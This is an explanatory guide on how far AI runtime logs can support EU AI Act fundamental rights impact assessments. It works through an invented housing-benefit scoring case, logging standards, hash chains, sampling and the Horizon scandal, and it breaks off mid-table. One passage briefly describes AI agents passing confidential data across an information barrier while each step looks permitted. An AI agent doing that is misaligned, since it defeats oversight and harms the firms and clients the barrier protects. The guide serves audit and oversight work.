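# What runtime telemetry can and cannot prove in AI impact assessments

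## What an AI impact assessment asks and what telemetry records

An AI impact assessment is an organisation's written analysis, prepared before it starts using an automated system, of how the system may affect people. Suppose a benefits agency in an EU country has bought software that gives every new claim for housing benefit a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the claim more closely resembles past claims that were found to contain errors or fraud. Claims that score 0.75 or more go to an officer, who may demand more documents and withhold payment until they arrive. Before the software scores any real claims, the agency must write down whom this may hurt, how, and what it will do about it. In EU law, this document is called a fundamental rights impact assessment, or FRIA.

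Once in use, the software will also generate runtime telemetry, which is data that a system records automatically as it works, such as the time of each score and the name of the officer who closed each review. Telemetry is precise and easy to collect. An assessment contains many statements that need evidence, and how much telemetry can contribute depends on the statement. "Officers reject one flag in twenty" is a finding, a statement of fact that evidence could show to be true or false. Whether a three-week delay in rent money is acceptable for the sake of catching errors is a deployer judgement, a reasoned decision on a question that no measurement settles. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, here the agency, and the provider is the company that developed it and sells it under its own name. The members of a household know how those three weeks affect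 them, but the agency mostly does not. These members are affected persons, a term that covers anyone whose rights or interests the use touches, whether or not the system holds a record of them.

### Who must assess, and from when

The duty to write a FRIA comes from Article 27 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up consolidation by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the article's new text.

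Article 27 applies to systems that count as high-risk because of their purpose. Annex III of the Act lists those purposes, which include hiring, education, policing, border control and decisions on who may receive essential public benefits. Public bodies and private entities that provide public services must assess any such system they deploy. Other deployers must do so only if they use the system to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. A bank that scores borrowers must therefore write a FRIA, but an ordinary private employer that uses AI to rank job applicants does not have to. The benefits agency must write one because it is a public body deploying an Annex III system.

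The duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Only Annex III systems need a FRIA, so the December 2027 date applies here. The agency has bought a newly released product and plans to start using it in March 2028, after that date.

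A system that was on the market before December 2027 generally comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The duty in Article 27 attaches to first use, and the article leaves open how it will work for a system in its fifth year of service.

### The six elements

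Article 27(1) lists what the assessment must contain, under letters (a) to (f).

Element (a) is a description of the processes in which the agency will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose. The provider sets that purpose in the instructions for use, the sales material and the technical documentation. If the provider built the score to sort new claims and the agency also plans to run it on ten years of old ones, the description should show the mismatch. Element (b) is the period and frequency of use, for example every working day for an initial two years, on about 4,000 claims a month. Element (c) is the categories of people and groups that the use is likely to affect in its specific context. These include claimants, but holding a payment also affects their partners, children and landlords.

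Element (d) is the hardest. The agency must set out the specific risks of harm to the people it has just listed, taking into account what the provider has told it. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The agency can estimate the probability that the system flags a correct claim if somebody checks which flags were wrong. But no record shows how severe it is to have a month's rent withheld by mistake. The agency has to judge that using accounts from people who have lived through it. An assessment that gives only an error rate leaves out severity.

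Element (e) is a description of how the agency will implement human oversight, following the instructions for use. Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it disregard or reverse its output and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. Article 26 requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Because element (e) requires only a description, an agency could complete it truthfully from an organisation chart and a training plan, before any officer has disagreed with a score.

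Element (f) covers the measures the agency will take if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint mechanisms.

Most of what Article 27 requires is description and forecast. None of the six elements requires the agency to state whether it should go ahead at all, and the article does not expressly require it to consult the people affected.

When the assessment is complete, the agency must notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, of the results. Article 27 does not require the authority's approval. In similar cases, the article also allows a deployer to rely on an earlier FRIA or on an impact assessment that the provider has already made.

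The duty continues while the system is in use. If the agency considers that any of the six elements has changed or gone out of date, it must update the information. Relying on the agency's own opinion is a weak point, since an agency that never checks will rarely conclude that something has changed. The separate duty to monitor the system, discussed below with the logging rules, partly makes up for this.

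### Overlap with the data protection assessment

The agency will almost certainly also need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for scoring benefit claimants. EU data protection law requires one when the processing of personal data is likely to create high risk. The 2024 text of Article 27 provided that the FRIA "shall complement" the DPIA but did not specify how. Under the amended version, where the DPIA already meets one of the article's obligations, the agency may cross-refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA.

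Some organisations will prefer a single file for the DPIA and the FRIA. The 64-page *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* begins with a shared description of the project, covering the personal data, processing operations, AI system and actors involved. It then has separate headings for whether a DPIA and a FRIA are necessary, followed by the data protection questions.

Cross-references to the DPIA can leave gaps in the FRIA, because a DPIA starts from the processing of personal data and can omit people about whom the agency holds none, such as a landlord or a child. Agreement between the two assessments may also be weaker evidence than it appears. Article 26(9) requires the agency to use the provider's product information for its DPIA, and element (d) requires it to take the same information into account for the FRIA. If the provider's accuracy figure is wrong, both assessments will repeat the error,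 so finding the same figure in both counts as only one piece of evidence.

### The draft template

On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft of the form that deployers will have to use for the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, developed the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The form follows the structure of Article 27(1), with questions to guide deployers through each element. An accompanying draft explanatory notice gives guidance on which deployers need a FRIA, when they must make it, and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations.

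Comments on the draft are open until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the draft on one of their own systems. Use of the final template will be compulsory, and the agency will send the completed form to the market surveillance authority. The Commission will also turn the template into an automated tool on its online information platform for the Act. This should save effort, though automating such forms also carries risks.

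The agency can start before then. Mantelero's *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) traces the obligation's origins and proposes key elements for a model template, two years before the official draft. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the assessment into five phases and addresses public authorities in particular.

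Other jurisdictions have comparable duties under other names. The usual general term is "algorithmic impact assessment". Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete one before putting an automated decision system into production. In the United States, a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to assess the impact of AI uses that it classes as high-impact.

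### Logs, traces and metrics

Telemetry comes in a few standard forms. The basic one is the log, a time-stamped record of single events. On a Tuesday in March 2028 the agency's system might write these three entries:

```
2028-03-14T09:26:53Z  score_produced  claim=48213  model=2.3.1  score=0.81  threshold=0.75  result=flag  trace=7f3a
2028-03-14T14:02:10Z  review_opened   claim=48213  officer=R17  trace=7f3a
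2028-03-14T14:02:49Z  review_closed   claim=48213  officer=R17  result=upheld  trace=7f3a
```

If the entries are accurate, version 2.3.1 of the model gave claim 48213 a score of 0.81, above the threshold, and officer R17 opened the case that afternoon and upheld the flag 39 seconds later. The entries don't record whether the claim contained an error or anything about the claimant after 14:02.

The code 7f3a at the end of each line links the entries into a trace, a set of records that follow one request through all the components that handled it. A full trace of this claim would probably start earlier, with a query to an income register, and end later, with the program that prints the letter asking for more papers. These other components matter because a claimant may suffer even when the model worked as designed, for example if the register returned last year's income.

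A metric is a number that summarises many events. Suppose the agency scores 4,000 claims in March, the system flags 600 of them, and officers reject 30 of the flags. The flag rate is 15 percent. The override rate, the share of outputs that human reviewers change or reject, is 5 percent of the flagged claims that officers reviewed, or 0.75 percent of all scores. Metrics appear on managers' dashboards and, quite often, in assessments. They also omit detail about individual events, so an agency that keeps the 5 percent figure and deletes the entries behind it cannot later find out whether most of those 30 claimants were self-employed.

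### What the Act requires systems to log

Article 12 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant for three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or may have been substantially modified, supporting the provider's monitoring of its product on the market, and letting the deployer monitor the system in operation. Supporting the FRIA is not one of these purposes, so a provider could in principle satisfy Article 12 with logs that are of little help to the agency's assessment, such as ones with no field for an officer's reasons.

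The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a watchlist. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. For a benefits score, the provider decides what is relevant to log, and technical standards on logging are still in draft. The agency can best protect itself by checking the instructions for use before it buys the system, because Article 13 requires them to describe, where relevant, how a deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

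Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. Other law, particularly data protection law, may provide otherwise. Financial institutions must keep their logs with the documentation already required under financial services law.

Each duty covers only the logs under that organisation's control. If the provider hosts the scoring software on its own servers, the provider may hold the score entries and the agency the review entries, and reconstructing the trace of claim 48213 requires both. Neither article requires them to share logs with each other, so before signing the purchase contract, the agency needs to secure a clause giving it access to the provider's logs.

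The agency can use the logs to help meet its duties under Article 26(5), which requires it to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use. If it has reason to think that even correct use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. It must also report serious incidents, which the Act defines to include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

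### The timing problem

All of this recording starts when the system starts, and the agency has to finish its first FRIA by then. Any telemetry in that FRIA must therefore come from somewhere other than the use being assessed, and readers should check its source.

Telemetry may come from a pilot. The agency could score incoming claims for two months without showing officers the results, so that they decide every claim as before. The logs would then give a fair estimate of how many claims the system will flag, and comparing the flags with the officers' decisions would give a first idea of how often it is wrong. But because nobody acts on the flags, the pilot cannot show how officers respond to a score or how claimants respond to a letter. A pilot in which officers act on the scores would provide more evidence, but it also looks very much like first use, in which case the FRIA has to come before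 the pilot. The Act exempts testing before a system goes on the market, but expressly excludes testing in real-world conditions from that exemption.

Figures may also come from the provider, which must state in its instructions for use the level of accuracy that deployers can expect, the known circumstances that may affect it and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for specific groups. Most of these figures come from tests on data that the provider chose. They are evidence about the product, but they support a finding about the agency's own claimants only if the agency can show that the test population resembled those claimants.

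The agency may instead use logs from another deployment, such as a neighbouring agency that has run the same software for a year. Article 27 permits reliance on earlier assessments in similar cases but does not define "similar". The neighbour may use a threshold of 0.6, have twice the staff per flagged claim, or serve a town with few self-employed people. Its logs can be accurate and still describe a different use. The agency has to judge whether the two uses are similar enough, and it ought to write down the differences it considered.

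Telemetry provides its strongest evidence in the remaining route, the later update, because by then it comes from the actual use. If the FRIA predicted 600 flags a month and the logs show 900, part of the assessment is clearly out of date. This works only if the agency wrote predictions that a log could contradict. Entries like the ones above could refute "officers will spend at least fifteen minutes on each flagged claim", but "officers will review flags carefully" is too vague for any log to refute.

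The retention period also limits the evidence available to a review. An agency that keeps logs for the minimum six months may delete its March 2028 entries in September. If it then reviews the assessment on the first anniversary, it will have no logs from the launch period, when officers were new to the system and mistakes were perhaps most frequent. The agency can avoid this by reviewing the assessment within the first six months, or by keeping logs longer if data protection law allows.

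The table shows what each source can supply for each of the six elements in the benefits agency's case. "Records" includes documents as well as telemetry. Entries that begin "after launch" are not available for a first assessment unless a pilot or a similar deployment provides a substitute.

| Element of Article 27(1) | Records | Deployer judgement | Affected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Processes in which the agency will use the system | Work instructions; traces from a pilot | Whether the planned use stays within the provider's intended purpose | What the process demands of a claimant, such as which papers are hard to get |
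| (b) Period and frequency of use | Past claim volumes; after launch, counts of scores | How long to run the system before reconsidering it | How it feels to go through repeated checks |
| (c) Categories of people and groups affected | Claim files, for the people who appear in them | Which groups to examine separately, and how far beyond claimants to look | Who else depends on the payment; who gave up on claiming |
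| (d) Specific risks of harm | The provider's accuracy figures; error rates, where someone has checked the outcomes | How severe each harm is, and whether the aim justifies the risk | What a wrongly withheld payment costs a household |
| (e) Human oversight | Instructions for use, rosters and training records; after launch, review times and override rate | How much time and authority officers get | Whether an explanation or objection reached someone who could change the result |
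| (f) Measures if the risks materialise | Written procedures; after launch, complaint counts and incident logs | What triggers a suspension, and who decides on it | Whether they knew they could complain, and whether they dared |

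## Testing whether a log can answer the question

An accurate log can still fail to answer a question. Suppose the benefits agency writes in its FRIA, "We never withhold a payment before an officer has reviewed the flag." This is a finding, because events could prove it false. After a few months, the agency's log will hold thousands of entries named `review_opened` and `review_closed`. Before citing them, the assessor should check whether they could show that the claim is true or false, which mostly takes careful reading.

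### From a finding to a yes-or-no question

The procedure has three steps:

1. Write the finding as a yes-or-no question about particular events.
2. List the facts on which the answer depends, without looking at the log.
3. Look for each fact in the record and note whether it is there, partly there or missing.

An assessor who opens the log before settling the question will tend to narrow the question to what the log records. For example, "Did an officer review the flag?" becomes "Is there a `review_closed` entry?", and the answer to that is nearly always yes.

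Suppose the agency withheld the rent money on claim 48213. The question is then whether an officer reviewed the flag beforehand. The log has three entries for the claim: its score, officer R17 opening the review, and the review closing 39 seconds later.

| Fact on which the answer depends | Is it in the record? |
|---|---|
| The system flagged this claim | Yes: `result=flag` |
| R17 was an officer with authority to review flags | Partly: the log gives a code, and only the staff roster shows who R17 was and what that person could decide that day |
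| What R17 did counts as a review under the agency's rules | No: a programmer chose the name `review_closed`, and the log holds nothing about what R17 read |
| The agency withheld the payment at a certain time | No: that event is in the payment system |
| The review concerned this flag and came before the withholding | Only if the payment record carries the claim number or trace code, and the clocks of the two systems agree |

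The correct result is "cannot determine from this record". To close these gaps, the payment system should write an entry with the trace code whenever it stops a payment, and the agency needs a written rule on what an officer must do for a review to count. Both are easy to arrange before launch, but entries that were never written cannot be recovered afterwards.

A quick way to run the third step is to imagine two sequences of events that would leave identical log entries. In one, R17 knows this type of claim well, sees at once that a payslip is missing, and upholds the flag. In the other, R17 is clearing the queue before a meeting and upholds the flag without opening anything. Both produce the same three entries, so the entries cannot show which one happened.

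The agency's sentence also contains the word "never", so a single payment withheld without a review would refute it. To confirm it, the agency must check every withheld payment, including any missing from the log. Findings that something "always" or "never" happens therefore depend on the log being complete, while a finding about one claim needs only that claim's records.

### The evidentiary-adequacy criterion

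Janssen's technical report *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (July 2026) presents a general form of this kind of check. The report deals mainly with AI agents, which are systems that choose their own steps as they run, but Janssen notes that the structure is not specific to AI.

A log can answer a question if there is a procedure that gives the correct answer from the log alone in every case the question covers. If two courses of events would leave the same log but the question has a different correct answer for each, no such procedure exists, which is why the test with two invented stories works.

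Janssen then considers questions of the form "Did an event of type X, belonging to legal category C, stand in relation R to an event of type Y?" A record can answer such a question only if it contains, explicitly or in some equivalent form, both a typing that maps the recorded event to the legal category and the relation itself. The relation might be which event came from which, who had authority, or what was valid at the time. In the agency's question, X is whatever R17 did, C is "review", Y is the withholding, and R is "before, and about the same flag". The log records X under a suggestive name but does not contain C or R.

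The report tests four questions against a bare action log, which records only that an action occurred, when it occurred, and whether the system permitted it.

*Did protected data leave the controlled environment?* A bare log can show that a component sent something, but not whether the content belonged to a protected class or the channel crossed an external boundary. To show that, the log needs typing, which means labels for the kind of data and the kind of channel. If the agency's scoring software sends a file to an address every night, somebody must have labelled the file as containing, say, disability data and the address as belonging to an outside contractor.

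*Was a human able to intervene?* The log shows that the action went ahead. To answer the question, it would also have to record whether a person had the authority to stop the action and enough time to do so. Establishing whether that person could have intervened in practice would take more evidence.

*Did the information barrier hold?* Janssen's example has two AI agents in one organisation. Agent A may read a deal room full of confidential information about a transaction, and agent B may send messages to a trading desk. Each action is permitted, so a check that looks at one action at a time will pass both. The barrier is breached if something A read reaches the desk through B. The record can show this only if it labels the deal room and the desk as on opposite sides of the barrier and includes provenance, meaning the links that show which data came from where.

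*Was delegated authority valid at the moment of use?* The log shows that someone used a permission, but not whether the permission had been granted, covered this act, and was still in force. If the agency withdrew R17's reviewing rights at noon on 14 March 2028, the review at 14:02 was unauthorised, but the log would be the same.

One objection is that the criterion is trivial, because a bare log lacks the typing and the relation by definition and so cannot answer questions that depend on them. Janssen accepts that it would be trivial if the records now in use already carried both features, so its practical value depends on how real logs are built. Janssen's report proposes an experiment on a related point. Three panels of practitioners would receive the same cases, drawn from EU enforcement on automated decisions. One panel would get an action log, another the log plus provenance links,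 and the third a record with both links and legal types. Panel members could answer yes, no or "cannot determine from this record". If the first panel did as well as the third on questions that depend on a relation, the criterion would be false or trivial for that setting. As of the July 2026 version, recruitment had not begun.

The criterion is also necessary but not sufficient, since a record can meet it and still be incomplete, selectively compiled or wrongly typed. For example, labelling R17's 39 seconds "review" satisfies the typing requirement even if nobody reviewed anything. Somebody usually decides the mapping to a legal category, and the assessment should state who decided and under what rule.

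Janssen excludes fairness, non-discrimination, robustness, explainability and transparency, because these concern patterns of behaviour or require evaluation. For example, finding out whether the system wrongly flags self-employed claimants more often than others requires different methods, because it takes a statistical analysis of many cases. The criterion also covers only what is recorded. If an officer reads a note on one screen and retypes it on another, no provenance link will connect the two.

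In Janssen's reading, a bare log may satisfy part of the duty to record events under Article 12 of the AI Act without showing that the human oversight required by Article 14 was possible. The report does not claim that the Act prescribes a particular log format.

### What the draft standards would have systems log

Two technical standards are meant to fill in what Article 12 leaves open. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, is preparing prEN 18229-1, and the international bodies ISO and IEC have drafted ISO/IEC 24970. prEN 18229-1 refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and ties it to the Act.

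CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. A system could therefore log "no officer opened the review within five days", which would matter to a claimant waiting for rent money. The draft would have providers choose which events to log according to the purposes in Article 12. It counts interference with fundamental rights as a harm whether or not the person affected is aware of it.

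The draft explains traceability under Article 12 more narrowly, as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Logs could fully meet that test without showing whether the agency treated the holder of claim 48213 correctly.

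CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the European edition of the international draft, groups the triggers for logging under operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Operation covers software errors, unusual inputs, and user requests and their outcomes. Automated monitoring covers model drift, inputs from outside the system's domain and the detection of unwanted bias. A log entry may contain a timestamp, the component or person it came from, an event code (such as one for a user override), the data itself and a severity level. The event code classifies the event only in technical terms, so someone still has to decide whether what the software records as an "override" counts as one for the assessment.

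The draft also requires links between events, but only where they are necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. A provider could reasonably conclude that it doesn't have to provide a link to the agency's payment system. The agency can ask to see that reasoning, because the technical documentation must explain and justify how the provider decided which events to log.

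VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, indicates that entries under the same draft would contain error codes and messages, failed operations, retries, fallbacks and escalation, along with times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. These entries mainly record software faults. When the system wrongly flags a correct claim, the software has not malfunctioned, so no error code appears.

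Neither text yet gives a provider legal cover. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reports that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage by 5 June 2026. The German standards institute's project page, *Artificial intelligence* (DIN, 2026), now lists it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still marks the European version as a final draft. The European prEN 18229-1 went out for comment, a stage called enquiry, on 28 May 2026, and CEN's catalogue gives its publication date as 30 May 2027. A temporary measure lets urgent AI standards skip the final formal vote if the enquiry goes well, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Comments made during the enquiry would then wait for the next edition, so a weakness reviewers find in 2026 could remain in the published text.

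The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, after a standard is published, the Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard may presume that its product conforms to the matching requirements of the Act only once the standard is referenced there. EN 18286, the standard on quality management, was referenced there on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). An agency buying software for March 2028 should therefore ask which edition of which draft the provider worked from, and should not accept "compliant with the logging standard" as an answer.

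### How hashing reveals later changes

Besides checking that the log contains the right facts, the assessor needs to check that nobody has changed it since the system wrote it. For example, an officer's manager might want the 39-second review to look longer, and changing its end time from 14:02:49 to 14:22:49 in a database takes one line of code.

The usual protection is a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string. A change of one character gives a completely different one, and for a good function nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same result. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. With H as the function and the three entries for claim 48213:

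```
h1 = H(score entry)
h2 = H(h1, opening entry)
h3 = H(h2, closing entry)
```

If the manager edits the closing entry, anyone who recalculates h3 from the edited text gets a string that differs from the stored one. The manager can also replace the stored h3, but h4 covers h3, so the mismatch moves to the next entry. To hide the edit, the manager must recalculate every hash from h3 to the end of the log.

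After someone edits an entry, a computer can recompute the later hashes in seconds, so the chain proves little while the agency holds the only copy. It becomes useful when someone outside the agency's control keeps an earlier hash. If the agency sends the latest hash to its external auditor every night, an edit made on 20 March to an entry from 14 March will change the hash for the night of the 14th, and it will no longer match the auditor's copy. This comparison can't detect an edit made on the afternoon of the 14th, before that night's hash was sent.

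A Merkle tree does the same job with shorter proofs. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value, the root, remains. With the printing of the letter to the claimant as a fourth entry, the tree looks like this:

```
             root = H(N12, N34)
            /                  \
    N12 = H(L1, L2)      N34 = H(L3, L4)
      /       \             /       \
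    L1         L2         L3         L4
   score     opened     closed     letter
```

To prove that the closing entry belongs to the log, the agency hands over the entry along with L4 and N12. The recipient hashes the entry to get L3, combines L3 with L4 to get N34, combines N12 with N34, and compares the result with the root that the auditor received. The agency doesn't have to disclose the other entries, so an appeal tribunal could check one claimant's records without seeing anybody else's.

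*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a system that keeps a Merkle tree of everything an AI agent does on a person's own computer. The proofs stay small because each level of the tree adds only one hash. In a log of 10,000 entries, the proof for one entry took 448 bytes. This is the expected size, since 10,000 entries need 14 levels (2^14 is 16,384) and 14 hashes of 32 bytes come to 448. A second kind of proof shows that today's log begins with yesterday's log, unchanged.

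Zhang acknowledges that PunkGo does not defend against someone with full administrator rights on the machine, who can stop the program, edit the stored data and rebuild the whole tree. Zhang proposes special hardware and outside copies of the root as remedies. PunkGo is designed mainly to guard against an untrustworthy AI agent, on the assumption that the recording program can be trusted. In an impact assessment, the worry is often that the organisation will tamper with the record, because it has a reason to make the record look better and its own staff administer it.

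### What hashing cannot reveal

Hashing compares a log only with an earlier state of the same log, not with what actually happened, so it cannot detect three kinds of defect.

A hash cannot show that an entry was false when it was recorded. If the income register returns last year's figure and the system records it as this year's, the hash will protect the wrong figure from then on. If a colleague works under R17's login, the log will continue to attribute that work to R17.

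Some events also never enter the log. An officer may telephone a claimant and agree to wait for the papers. During an outage, staff may work from a printed list. A logging component may run out of memory, so the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 requires the documentation to specify how the system handles such a failure. Numbering the entries helps a little, since a jump from 5,016 to 5,018 shows that an entry is missing, but it can't reveal an event that never received a number.

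The only way to find missing events is to compare the log with a source that does not depend on it. In the March example, officers upheld 570 flags. Suppose the payment system shows that the agency withheld money on 612 scored claims. If the agency is supposed to withhold money only after an officer upholds a flag, at least 42 of those claims have no logged decision to support the withholding. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a missing bank account number, but the agency cannot write "never" in its assessment until it has checked those claims. It can also compare the log with postal records, appeal files and complaints.

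The remaining defect is redaction before hashing. Logging software often filters entries as it writes them, and the ISO/IEC draft lists filtering and redaction among the tasks a logging component may perform. For example, an officer might type "claimant in hospital, cannot send papers until April" and a filter might delete the note because it contains health data. The system then hashes what is left, so every later check will succeed even though the log no longer contains the fact that made the withholding unreasonable.

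The system can avoid this problem by moving the sensitive note to a separate, restricted store and putting only a hash of the note in the log. In a dispute, the agency produces the note, and a matching hash shows that nobody has altered it since it was logged. If data protection law requires deletion, the agency deletes the note and the rest of the chain still verifies. Before hashing, the system must add a long random string to the note and keep that string in the restricted store. Otherwise anyone could hash a list of likely notes and see which one matches.

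### Sampling

Storing complete traces is expensive, so monitoring tools commonly keep only a share of them. Suppose the agency's tool keeps a random 10 percent, and 20 harmful decisions occur in a month. The tool has a 90 percent chance of discarding the trace of each harmful decision. If it decides separately for each trace, the chance that it discards all 20 is 0.9 to the power 20, or about 12 percent. If that happens, an assessor who searches the month's traces will find none of the harmful decisions.

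The agency is more likely to keep exactly one of the 20 traces (about 27 percent) than none, but this also misleads, because one bad trace is easy to dismiss as an isolated mistake. The agency would have to keep about 21 percent of all traces to push the chance of missing all 20 below 1 percent. These figures assume that the tool decides independently whether to keep each trace. If the 20 decisions came from a single faulty batch that the tool keeps or discards as a whole, the chance of missing all 20 is 90 percent.

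If a tool keeps 10 percent of traces, an individual claimant's trace will be missing nine times out of ten, even when the sample is large enough to estimate the average review time well. Some tools also keep every trace that contains a software error, but wrongly flagging a correct claim produces no such error, so this rule would not preserve her trace.

Sampling can be acceptable. The agency may have a complete log of scores and reviews and a separate sampled set of detailed traces. The assessor has to find out which one a figure came from, because dashboards seldom make the source obvious.

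### Retention and data minimisation

The minimum retention period of six months creates a similar gap that is easier to foresee. The holder of claim 48213 receives her letter in March 2028 and appeals. The appeal body decides nine months later, in December. By then, an agency that keeps logs only for the minimum period will have deleted the entries of 14 March. The case file will still contain the letter and the outcome, but the score, the threshold, the model version and the 39 seconds will be gone. She needed those facts to argue that nobody had looked at her claim.

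The agency cannot keep everything indefinitely. EU data protection law limits personal data to what is necessary for its purpose (data minimisation) and does not allow an organisation to hold identifiable data for longer than that purpose requires. A full trace of a housing benefit claim contains income, rent and household members, and the log also records how individual officers work. Storing many of these records creates a risk for the people they describe.

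Under one principle in the draft of prEN 18229-1, if a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, logs must be kept until the harm can be identified and attributed. A family that loses its flat because the rent payments stopped has suffered such harm, and it may take a court case to establish why they stopped.

The agency can keep a small set of fields for every claim until the appeal period ends: the times, model version, score, threshold, result, officer code, reason for the decision and any action on the payment. It can delete the detailed inputs earlier. As soon as a claimant complains or appeals, it should suspend deletion of everything linked to the trace for that claim, including anything the provider holds.

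Once the inputs are deleted, the agency cannot discover that the register supplied the wrong year's income for a person who never complained. The deployer decides which facts to give up, and the FRIA should name the findings that the agency will no longer be able to check after each deletion date.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The British Post Office's Horizon system shows how much damage computer records can do when nobody has to test them. Faults in Horizon, the accounting software used in post office branches, caused shortfalls to appear in branch accounts, and the sub-postmasters who ran the branches took the blame. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at more than 900. Many of the accused went to prison for theft or false accounting.

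English courts treated the records as reliable from the start. Under the common law, courts presume that a computer worked properly until someone produces evidence that it did not, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had previously required the party relying on a computer record to show that the machine was working properly. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, attributes the presumption that replaced section 69 to the Law Commission, which advises on law reform.

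Courts have applied the presumption in civil and criminal cases since 1999. Computer Weekly reported that it left Horizon defendants having to explain the system's problems to a jury when they could only point to the shortfalls. The evidence that could have rebutted the presumption was inside software they did not control.

A hash chain would not have protected the sub-postmasters, because Horizon produced wrong balances and the chain would have preserved them. The yes-or-no test would have revealed the problem. The prosecution's question was whether the sub-postmaster had taken money, but the record could show only that the software's total exceeded the cash in the branch. Theft and a software error would both leave that same entry, so the record could raise a suspicion but not prove theft. Convictions also relied on the presumption that the computer was working properly.

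The rule is under review but had not changed at the last parliamentary debate on it, in March 2026. The government opened a 12-week call for evidence in January 2025, and in a Ministry of Justice statement the justice minister Sarah Sackman opposed "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records the next attempt to change it, on 11 February 2026, when Baroness Chakrabarti proposed Amendment 61 to the bill. The amendment would require prosecutors to offer a reasonable demonstration that the hardware and software they rely on is reliable. The legal reform charity JUSTICE's briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) described such a requirement as a safeguard against another Horizon, and as even more important now that AI and deepfakes are entering the courts.

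Early in 2026 a minister, Lord Stockwood, said work was under way to bring the issue of the legal presumption on computer evidence to its "logical conclusion" (GRIP, *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*). But on 10 March 2026 the Lords heard a complaint that the Victims and Courts Bill still left the presumption in place (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

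The English rule does not bind a benefits agency in the EU, but its officers can still make the same presumption. A claimant insists that she uploaded her payslip on 20 March. The log has no upload entry, so an officer concludes that she did not send it. That conclusion holds only if the system would have recorded an upload. To find out, the agency can check for outages that day, look for other claimants with the same complaint, and upload a test file to see what the log records. The agency could fairly adopt the test in Amendment 61, under which whoever relies on the log should be able to reasonably demonstrate that it works.

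### A checklist for the logs

An assessor can run these checks on each finding that cites telemetry. If a finding fails a check, the agency should withdraw it or narrow it to what the record supports.

| Property | Check | The log fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Compare counts with a source outside the logging system, such as payments or letters; ask for the sampling rate, the filters and the deletion date | Events in the other source have no entry, or the entries will be gone before an appeal is decided |
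| Integrity | Recalculate the hashes and compare them with a value that an outsider received soon after the events | The only copy of the earlier value is in the hands of whoever runs the log |
| Meaning | Write the yes-or-no question, list the facts, and invent two courses of events that would leave the same entries | One of the two makes the finding true and the other makes it false |
| Control | Find out who can switch logging off, change its fields, edit entries or delete them, at the provider as well as the agency | The agency cannot obtain the entries it cites, or the people whose conduct is in question can alter them unnoticed |

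## Describing the use of the system and the people affected

Before launch, the first three elements of the FRIA (how the agency will use the system, how often, and on whom) are based on plans and estimates. Once the system is running, telemetry is the best evidence for the first two and partial evidence for the third.

In this invented example, the benefits agency reviews its assessment in March 2029, after using the system for a year and keeping the basic log fields throughout. The log is consistent with part of the assessment and contradicts the rest.

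| Written in the FRIA | Recorded in the first year |
|---|---|
| Use every working day | Use every working day and on three Sunday nights |
| About 4,000 claims a month | 48,000 scoring events, or 4,000 a month |
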